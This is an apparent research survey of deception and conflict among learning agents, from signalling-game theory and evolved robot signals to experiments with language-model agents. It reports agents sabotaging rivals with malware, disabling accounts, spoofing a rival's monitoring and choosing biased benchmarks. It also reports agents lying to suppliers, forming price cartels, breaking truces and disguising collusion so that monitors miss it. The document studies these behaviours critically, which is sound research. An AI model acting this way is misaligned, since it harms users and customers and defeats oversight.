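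*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of such messages. A sender has private information, and a receiver takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

In the standard case, the truth is a number x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver does best when its action equals x, and the sender does best when that action equals x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. With b = 0.1, the receiver can't rely on exact reports, because if it took them literally, the sender would add 0.1 to each one.

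A vaguer message can still be reliable. Let "low" mean that x is below a cut c, and "high" that it is above. The receiver responds with the middle of the interval, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. A sender exactly at the cut must be indifferent between these responses, so its ideal, c + b, must lie halfway between them:

c + b = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the responses are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees x = 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both responses. The sender prefers the response to "low" when x is below the cut and the response to "high" when x is above it, so it never gains by lying. A third message would require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. The "low" interval shrinks as the bias grows and disappears when the bias reaches 0.25. From then on, the sender would say "high" whatever it saw, so its messages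 carry no information.

Both sides do worse when communication breaks down. With a bias of 0.1, the receiver's average loss rises from 0.031 with two messages to 0.083 with none, and the sender's loss is 0.01 higher than the receiver's in each case.

Nobody is fooled in this equilibrium, because the sender's messages are vague but accurate and the receiver knows what they mean. A receiver can be deceived when its interpretation is wrong or out of date, which happens easily among learning agents because they keep changing how they use their signals.

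### How deception emerged without instructions

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes simulations in which robots evolved a deceptive signal. Colonies of ten robots searched for food in an arena that also contained poison. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The light had no set meaning, and using it carried no penalty. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that drew others to it risked losing its place.

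Floreano and colleagues evolved colonies of robots for 500 generations and varied two conditions. Each colony consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. The parents of each new generation were either the best fifth of all individual robots or the members of the best fifth of colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

In three combinations, robots evolved useful signals, lighting up either near the food or near the poison. Their colonies found food more efficiently than control colonies with the blue lights disabled. But unrelated robots that had been selected individually tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, and their colonies did worse than colonies with no blue light.

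Either relatedness or selection by colony was therefore enough to keep signals useful. A clone that gives up its place at the food makes room for a robot with the same genes, and a robot selected by colony benefits when the others eat. Both conditions bring the sender's interests closer to the listener's, as a smaller bias does in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Surprisingly, the robots still approached blue light in 17 of the 20 deceptive runs. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots at first flashed at random, and since they gathered around the food, more of the light came from there. Following the light therefore helped robots find food, and once they followed it, a robot could benefit from flashing away from the food. In a further experiment, robots that had to flash at random did evolve to approach the light. The attraction also weakened over the last 200 generations of the deceptive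 runs, as one would expect if the light was becoming less useful to the robots that followed it.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, found that competing robots quickly evolved to conceal where the food was. They never concealed it completely, because a robot gained less by suppressing information when its light already revealed little. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, around 60% of robots never lit up near food, while around 10% lit up there most of the time. About a third were strongly drawn to the light and another third avoided it. Staying dark near food is concealment, and it becomes deception, as the article's title calls it, only if other robots take darkness as a sign that there is no food.

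Reinforcement learning can also produce misleading messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) trained teams whose members turned their observations into strings of numbers and sent these to nearby teammates. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning. In two coverage tasks, six agents earned rewards for visiting cells that no agent had visited before. In a path-planning task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way.

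The table gives the average return of a cooperative agent, followed by that of the self-interested agent.

| Task | Fully cooperative team | Self-interested agent can't send messages | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
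| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 112% to 229%. In the coverage tasks, this mostly moved reward from one agent to another. In the first task, the group earned about 332 with the messages and 338 without them. In the second, it earned about 265 either way. In path planning, the messages cut the group's total from about 438 to 171.

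Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter to reconstruct a sender's observations from its messages. In the first coverage task, the interpreter's precision was 0.82 for cooperative agents and 0.29 for the self-interested one. The self-interested agent's messages also made the other agents' internal estimates of which cells had been visited less accurate. This is better evidence that it misled them, because the low precision alone might mean only that it used a different code. When the agents did not compete for the same cells, its messages made no difference to performance.

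When the cooperative agents resumed training, they recovered most of their losses. The self-interested agent ended up earning less than when it could not send messages. Listeners can thus learn to discount a liar if they have time to learn its policy. Blumenkamp and Prorok left for future work the case in which both sides keep learning.

Deception does not always emerge where one might expect it. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game in which four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to shoot him, and one neutral green soldier cuts down trees. Blue soldiers can't see anyone else's role, so they must judge the others by their actions. In some training runs, red received a bonus for actions that would lower the others' belief in its true role. The bonus was −log ρ, where

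ρ = (probability that a red soldier takes the action) / (probability of the action given the observer's current beliefs).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a soldier is red. If red soldiers would shoot in this situation half the time and others 10% of the time, the overall probability of shooting is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, so ρ is about 2.8. Shooting raises the observer's belief to 56%, and red loses about 1.0 in bonus. If red soldiers would walk away 10% of the time and others 30%, ρ is about 0.38. Walking away lowers the belief to 8% and earns red a bonus of about 0.96.

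Blue gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 against red soldiers trained with the bonus and 0.707 against those trained without it. A blue soldier that knew only the number of players in each role would have scored 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that blue did worse against the soldiers trained with the bonus than if it had observed nothing. But each average comes from four training runs and has a margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08, so this conclusion is uncertain. Red scored −7.21 with the bonus and −8.71 without it, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10.

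Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, perhaps because an effective deceptive strategy was too hard to find. The green soldier did learn to deceive, even though its reward did not depend on what happened to the general. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass as green, so green had to hide its role to avoid blue's attacks.

### Comparing promises with plans and actions

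Messages between language-model agents are easier to read because most are in ordinary language. The simplest test compares what an agent says it will do with what it does next. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a game with 20 agents, all run by GPT-5-mini. The agents managed industry and armies and could attack their neighbours. They all lost if they exhausted a shared biosphere, which the researchers had falsely told them they could regenerate. Before each turn, agents declared whom they would attack, if anyone.

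Across about 18,700 declarations, 44% did not match the agent's next action when the instructions said nothing about lying, and 65% did not match when the instructions permitted lying. Most mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the target it had named. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

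Some mismatches are not lies, since an agent might sincerely announce an attack and then call it off because its target has built a larger army. The 44% therefore probably includes some honest changes of plan. The rise to 65% is stronger evidence of deception, because agents had reasons to change their plans under both sets of instructions. The test also doesn't show whether other agents believed the declarations. The declarations do seem to have carried some information, because allowing them reduced the share of games that ended with the biosphere exhausted from 40% to 7%, although fewer individual agents survived.

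Researchers can distinguish a lie from a change of plan by recording an agent's plan before it speaks. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its move, and then chose its actual move. When an agent broke its word, the researchers counted this as premeditated if its plan had already differed from its announcement.

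How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another, and Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where rates were highest, over 90% of the breaks were premeditated. But when GPT-5.2 agents had to decide who would accept a loss for the group, only 4.5% of their breaks were premeditated. Comparing only announcements and actions would not have distinguished these cases.

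Even a premeditated false announcement can be harmless. In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each agent's payoff is 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each agent gains by ordering the expensive meal. Groups of Llama agents broke their word 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and their payoff averaged 2.99. GPT agents broke theirs 96.7% of the time, but they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, and their payoff was 2.00.

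Honesty does not guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT agents played together, both usually began by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. Within a few rounds, they were truthfully saying they would order the expensive meal. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

The main harm came when one agent trusted announcements that the others did not keep. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents had an average payoff of 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, because it acted on more false promises. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though every agent saw the others' announcements, moves and payoffs after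 each round.

Shi and colleagues warn that a private plan is also text that the model generates, so it may not reflect what determines the model's choice. The planning prompt also contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers could differ.

### Checking claims against the facts

An agent's plans and actions can't expose a lie about something other than its own behaviour, but a researcher who knows the truth can check such claims directly. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolving Deception*, where agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its abilities and costs. A client agent chose a winner based only on the bidders' statements, and an auditor with access to the profiles counted the false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

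The six models already made at least one deceptive claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, even when their instructions did not mention deception. Ying and colleagues then let each bidder reflect on a session and rewrite its strategy once. The share of turns containing deception rose for every model, including from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 40% to 60% for DeepSeek. Win rates also rose, from 6% to 48% for GPT-5 and from 4% to 20% for DeepSeek. The bidders' abilities had not changed, so they must have won more often because they presented themselves differently.

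This does not prove that the extra lies won the contracts, because the agents may also have become more persuasive in other ways. When Ying and colleagues told agents to favour honesty as they revised their strategies, Gemini won every contract. But the label "honesty-guided" is misleading, because about 40% of Gemini's turns contained deception and it made at least 5.3 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their strategies without guidance.

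Ying and colleagues found that the auditor's judgements closely matched those of humans, but they acknowledge that such an auditor can still miss subtle manipulation. They also tried asking the bidders whether they had lied. This worked perfectly for agents that had revised their strategies freely or with guidance towards honesty. It was less reliable after guidance towards deception, when Gemini admitted only 67% of its deceptive statements and Qwen 70%.

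Tests that look for false statements can miss deception that relies on vagueness. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 models play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the crew without being voted out. The models deceived mainly through hedged or ambiguous statements and rarely told outright lies. Deception became more common under social pressure but was not reliably linked to winning.

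### Testing the listener

The remaining approach is to measure how messages affect the agents that receive them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. The model isn't told that any scout may be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so the lies eventually contradict honest reports.

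Anthropic compared each model with two simple rules, one that trusts every report and one that ignores the lying scout once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models made up more of the difference in performance between the two rules. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The scripted scout is an easy opponent in one respect, because its lying rate never changes. A liar that learns might save its lies for facts that no other scout could check.

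Making listeners more suspicious is only a partial remedy. In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. For a group to choose correctly, an agent had to speak up against an apparent consensus, and the others had to believe it. Training that only rewarded distrust could improve results on the scout test but worsen them on this one.

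### Combining the tests

Each method covers only part of the definition of deception.

| Method | What it may wrongly count as deception | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a stated intention with the next action | Changed plans and harmless mismatches | False claims about facts, and vague statements |
| Compare a private plan with the message | Differences that the planning prompt encouraged | Intentions that the agent did not write down |
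| Compare a claim with the facts | Honest mistakes | Omissions, and true statements chosen to mislead |
| Measure the effect on the listener's belief | Noise and honest mistakes | Attempts that nobody believed |

Private plans and known facts help show whether the sender believed its own message. To find out whether the listener believed it, a designer can replay the same situation with a truthful message. If the listener acts the same way, the original message did not deceive it in Ward and colleagues' sense. If the sender falsely promises to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner would defect whichever message it received. A conditional cooperator would switch from cooperating to defecting when told the truth, raising its own payoff from 0 to 1 and lowering the liar's from 4 to 1.

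To test whether a sender is misleading others intentionally, the designer can keep its information the same, remove what it gains by misleading them, and let it learn again. If the false messages disappear, the gain was probably the reason for them, and changing the incentives may be enough to stop them. If they continue, the sender may be mistaken or using a code that the listener misreads, and a new reward would fix neither problem.

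## Sabotage, lying and broken deals among language-model agents

Language-model agents now run programs, send emails and spend money, so they have many more ways to harm one another than the agents in a grid game. In two sets of experiments from 2026, they sabotaged their rivals' work, lied to suppliers and broke agreements without being told to. The causes differed from case to case, so a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

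### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of one Claude model each had to migrate the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

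Every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own work and attacked everyone else's with increasingly aggressive malware. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and planted harmful code that seemed to come from someone else. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. This would be deception, as defined earlier, if the rival then believed its own program was running.

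Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent ended the conflict by force, usually by locking the others out of the server. In others, all but one agent became passive and refused to continue. An episode counted as a truce only if all three agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes ended without a settlement.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, left notes apologising for it, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

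These final outcomes make the newer models look more peaceful than they were. The Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, and in some episodes an agent won by force and then reversed its victory. Anthropic concludes that a model that is better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner. Such tests should therefore record the damage done along the way as well as the final state.

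### Why the agents fought

A simple set of payoffs helps to explain the fighting. Suppose there are only two agents, and an agent gets 6 if the backend ends up in its language and 0 if not. If both hold back and a human picks one of the two languages at random, each gets 3 on average. If only one attacks, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each wins half the time but loses 1 to the damage, for an average of 2. In the earlier notation, R = 3, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 2.

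An agent that cares only about its own task does better by attacking, whatever the other agent does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But here the joint reward is 6 both when neither agent attacks and when one attacks unopposed, so the third condition for a social dilemma, 2R > T + S, narrowly fails. A truce only prevents the losses that occur when both agents attack.

Mythos 5's truces suggest that its agents gave weight to something besides their own task. Suppose an agent also counts attacking a colleague that is holding back as a loss of 4. T then falls to 2, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. If the other agent holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q and attacking is worth 2, so the agent attacks when it believes q is below two thirds. An agent that mistakes a colleague's ordinary work for sabotage will underestimate q, and the two can end up in a fight that neither wanted.

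This fits Anthropic's observation that agents got out of the conflict when they recognised that the other agents had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals and kept escalating.

Agents can settle a conflict amicably and still fail the users who instructed them. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament comparing the application's performance in each language. In one of them, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen choosing them for that purpose. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions under a rule the agents had negotiated among themselves.

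### When copies make the same choice

All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, which can itself cause problems. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and an agent plans to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Against a partner that always cooperates, it gets 9 × 3 + 4 = 31, 1 more than it would get by cooperating to the end. But if its partner is a copy with the same plan, each gets 28. If each tries to defect before the other and both start in the sixth round, each gets 20.

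Similarity can also favour cooperation. If two copies always cooperate with the same probability p, the reward formula 1 − p + 3q becomes 1 + 2p, and its slope changes from −1 to +2. More generally, suppose a partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability c. The agent can then expect a reward of 3c if it cooperates and 4 − 3c if it defects, so cooperators do better when c is above two thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should act on this correlation, since its choice does not cause its partner's. An independent learner would not, because it treats its partner's behaviour as part of the environment.

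Copies can also ruin a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. Because the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Requesting access more often might help a single agent get ahead, but it doesn't help any of them when they all do it.

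Incentives explain part of this, but the agents also behaved alike when they had nothing to gain from it. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for a code branch. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers, but still to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

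### Competing vending machines

The agents in the migration experiment had no reason to want their colleagues to fail, apart from their instructions. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has studied agents that compete for money. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, according to TechFeed.

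Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the July 2026 games, gives more of the rules. The models knew that their rivals were also models, but not which ones, because they all had human pseudonyms. They could write to their "management" for help or to complain about a rival. Management always replied that it might or might not act on the report, and never intervened.

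The lab puts the models in an environment where misconduct can be profitable and watches what they do, without telling them to misbehave. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, the lab's co-founder Petersson (2026) compares this design to real life, where people who get away with tax fraud keep more money.

Claude Opus 4.6, which the lab tested in February 2026, lied to get better prices. Claude World reports that it won a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. But it had also bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier afterwards. According to Futurism, it also deliberately sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model made a record profit of $8,018,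 partly through such methods. The previous record was $5,478.

Opus 4.6 also organised a cartel with all three of its competitors, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The agents cooperated at their customers' expense, which is collusion. A designer who measured only the agents' joint profit would mistake this for a success.

### A price floor that lasted until everyone agreed

Agreements of this kind are tempting to break. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, competed to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

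To calculate the incentive, suppose that 300 customers a day all buy from the cheapest machine, and that machines with equal prices share them equally.

| Prices | Daily profit of the agent that cuts first | Daily profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $192 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $64 | $64 |
| All have cut to $1.51 | $1 | $1 |

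An agent that cuts its price by a cent almost triples its profit, and its rivals earn nothing until they respond. The rivals then have the same reason to cut by another cent. Greed and fear both push the agents to keep cutting, and their profits approach zero if nobody stops. Customers pay less after each cut, so helping these agents keep their word would not have been an improvement overall.

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. As Сизов recounts, Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but declined to report Sol to management, because it regarded the move as competition rather than fraud. It then lowered its price to $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

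Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with 2 for GPT and 1 for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts are hard to compare without the number of truces each model joined, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 also invented competitors' prices when it bargained with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games.

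Accounts of the result conflict. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won the contest with a record $11,182, which is also its average on Andon Labs' leaderboard for models that run a machine alone. According to TechFeed, Sol won the Arena with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 at about $7,000 and Kimi K3 at about $3,200, so the model that broke the most truces did not win. TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model can have a low average rate across many situations and a high rate in a competitive one.

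### What changed when Anthropic removed some training

Models can misbehave in the Arena because the game rewards it, because their training did, or both. A change that Anthropic made before releasing Opus 4.8 in May 2026 provides a rough natural experiment for separating these explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the previous version, Opus 4.7, had been trained with a focus on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then tested the new model on the same benchmark.

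Anthropic states that Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviours as Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the same day, reports that the lying and power-seeking had gone while price cartels had only become less frequent. In one case, Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they sold below the agreed price. The two organisations may disagree partly because Anthropic was discussing the benchmark in which a model runs its business alone. Andon Labs gives more detail and examined the transcripts itself, so its account is safer to rely on.

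| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training in business skills and resisting adversarial agents | Included | Removed |
| Deceptive or power-seeking conduct | Present | None found |
| Price cartels | Present | Present, but less often |
| Money sent to fraudulent wholesalers | Little | About 30 times as much |
| Final balance at maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance at high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

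This pattern suggests that the training had encouraged the lies. The cartels continued after it was removed, perhaps because the game still rewarded them. The change also made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit, like the trusting Llama agents in the restaurant game. It fell for scams, including one that took more than $9,000 in a single run, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

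The comparison does not isolate the effect of the business training, because the two models differed in other ways. The balances are a particularly poor measure of that effect. Opus 4.7 was ahead by $7,945 at maximum effort but by only $2,184 at high effort. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length at maximum effort that it had to compress its memory more often and lost information. Much of the larger gap may therefore be unrelated to the training.

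The lab's findings played a small part in the change, according to a post on X that Backlist reproduces, so this does not seem to be a good natural experiment, in which the change would come from an unrelated source. A developer that responds to a particular test may improve the test result more than behaviour elsewhere.

It is also somewhat unclear why Opus 4.8 behaved better. When it refused an unethical action, its reasoning usually mentioned possible punishment, whereas an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, had written about ethics and integrity. A model that refuses to avoid punishment may stop refusing when it expects none.

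### The improvement did not last

The next model in the series went back to some of the old behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Fable 5 finished last despite these tactics.

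In the lab's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that were attempts to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails does not account for the whole difference.

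Fable 5's reasoning shows that it colluded knowingly. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed reports another case in which it refused an invitation to fix prices while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A monitor that searched only for explicit agreements would have recorded this second case as good behaviour.

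The relapse shows that a developer cannot assume one model's improvement will carry over to the next. It isn't enough to identify which part of training was responsible, because Fable 5 is a different model, not Opus 4.8 with the old training restored.

Later results show that collusion and lying can also change separately. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Opus 4.8 had earlier formed cartels, but the lab could find no lies. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and averaged $10,530, compared with about $8,000 for each of the others.

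### Did the agents know it was a simulation?

A sceptic could object that the models knew they were playing a game, that bluffing in poker isn't dishonest, and that a simulated customer can't suffer from a missing refund. The models' reasoning gives this objection some support. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 as considering whether to skip a payment because the customers were only simulated. Petersson concedes that such cases are ambiguous, since they may show how a model treats simulated customers rather than real ones.

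The objection also applies to good behaviour. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided misconduct because it wondered what punishments the simulation might contain. Opus 4.8 may also have been better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in Anthropic's report, asked models to distinguish records of real use from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks. Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time, and Opus 4.7 68%. Some of the apparent improvement in behaviour could therefore be due to Opus 4.8 being better at recognising tests.

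However, 79% accuracy means about one judgement in five was wrong. If the errors were equally common in both directions, a model that lied only when it believed it was in a simulation would also lie in about a fifth of real cases. In a separate experiment, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity it associates with recognising a test, and Opus 4.8's behaviour changed only modestly.

A better answer is to make the tests more realistic. Andon Labs also lets models run real businesses, including a shop and radio stations. Petersson describes copying the full history of one of these businesses and continuing from that point in simulation. The models then show much less awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns, and the lab can repeat the same decision many times. In one such test, a listener asked a radio station to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches.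 Over 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played it more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never.

That experiment tested single agents, but its method could also be applied to a negotiation between rivals. Andon Labs' later *Make Me a Million-Bench* goes further by having models think up businesses and compete for profit in the real world. For now, the Arena results are good evidence that models find and use these strategies when they seem profitable, but a poor guide to how often the same models would do so with real customers.

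### Matching the remedy to the cause

Four causes of harmful behaviour recur in these experiments: conflicting instructions, a reward for winning, mistaken beliefs about rivals' motives, and identical agents making identical choices. More than one can be present at once. A designer can find out which of them matters by changing one feature of the situation at a time and seeing whether the harmful behaviour stops.

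To test whether conflicting instructions caused the sabotage in the migration experiment, the designer could give all three agents the same target language. If the sabotage stops, someone with authority over all three tasks should choose among them, and agents should stop and ask when they discover such a conflict. Separate servers would also work if the users could accept separate results. A bonus for cooperation would not help much, because one backend can't satisfy three users with different demands.

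When agents behave harmfully because they are rewarded for winning, the remedy is to change what they gain from that behaviour. The case of Opus 4.8 suggests that this can mean changing the training as well as the rules of the game. In the Arena, the lab could make management investigate complaints and fine agents that lie, then check whether they lie less often. It would also need to punish price agreements, because rules that only enforced promises would strengthen the cartels.

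Where agents misread one another's motives, the remedy to test is telling them from the start who else is working on the system and with what instructions. In the example above, this could raise an agent's estimate of q above two thirds and prevent the fight. It works only if the agents would rather settle than win. In the Arena, some agents lied even though they could explain themselves as much as they liked.

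The designer can test whether identical choices are causing a problem by replacing some of the copies with different models, or by giving each copy a different random number to use when deciding. If this relieves a crowded job queue, assigned turns or random delays should be enough. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on such rules. Varying the agents helps less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two different agents that both defect still get 1 each. Copies that both defect need a reason to cooperate instead, which would give them 3 each.

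## Changing what each agent is rewarded for

A designer who writes the agents' reward functions can add terms that make cooperating more rewarding than defecting, which researchers call reward shaping. The added terms change only the reward an agent learns from. The original payoffs still determine how many apples or coins it ends up with, so the designer needs to track both the shaped reward and the original one.

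### A weight on the partner's reward

The simplest addition is a fraction w of the partner's reward, so that the first agent maximises V₁ + wV₂. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating adds 3 to the partner's reward, the slope in p changes from −1 to −1 + 3w, which is positive once w exceeds one third. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the partner does. With w = ½, the shaped rewards are:

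| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Agent defects | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Two independent learners with this weight reach full cooperation from any starting point, and each actually earns 3. A weight barely above the threshold is risky, because the slope at w = 0.35 is only 0.05 and noise can easily hide it.

The agent also keeps cooperating with a selfish partner, because its shaped reward is 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. Its actual reward is then 0, while its partner's is 4. A designer who watched only the shaped reward would miss this exploitation, which matters most in groups that mix altruists with selfish agents.

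### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues tried terms that depend on the difference between rewards. They adapted a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which for two agents is

U₁ = r₁ − α·max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β·max(r₁ − r₂, 0).

The weight α penalises an agent for earning less than its partner, and β penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. In larger groups, each penalty is an average over the other agents.

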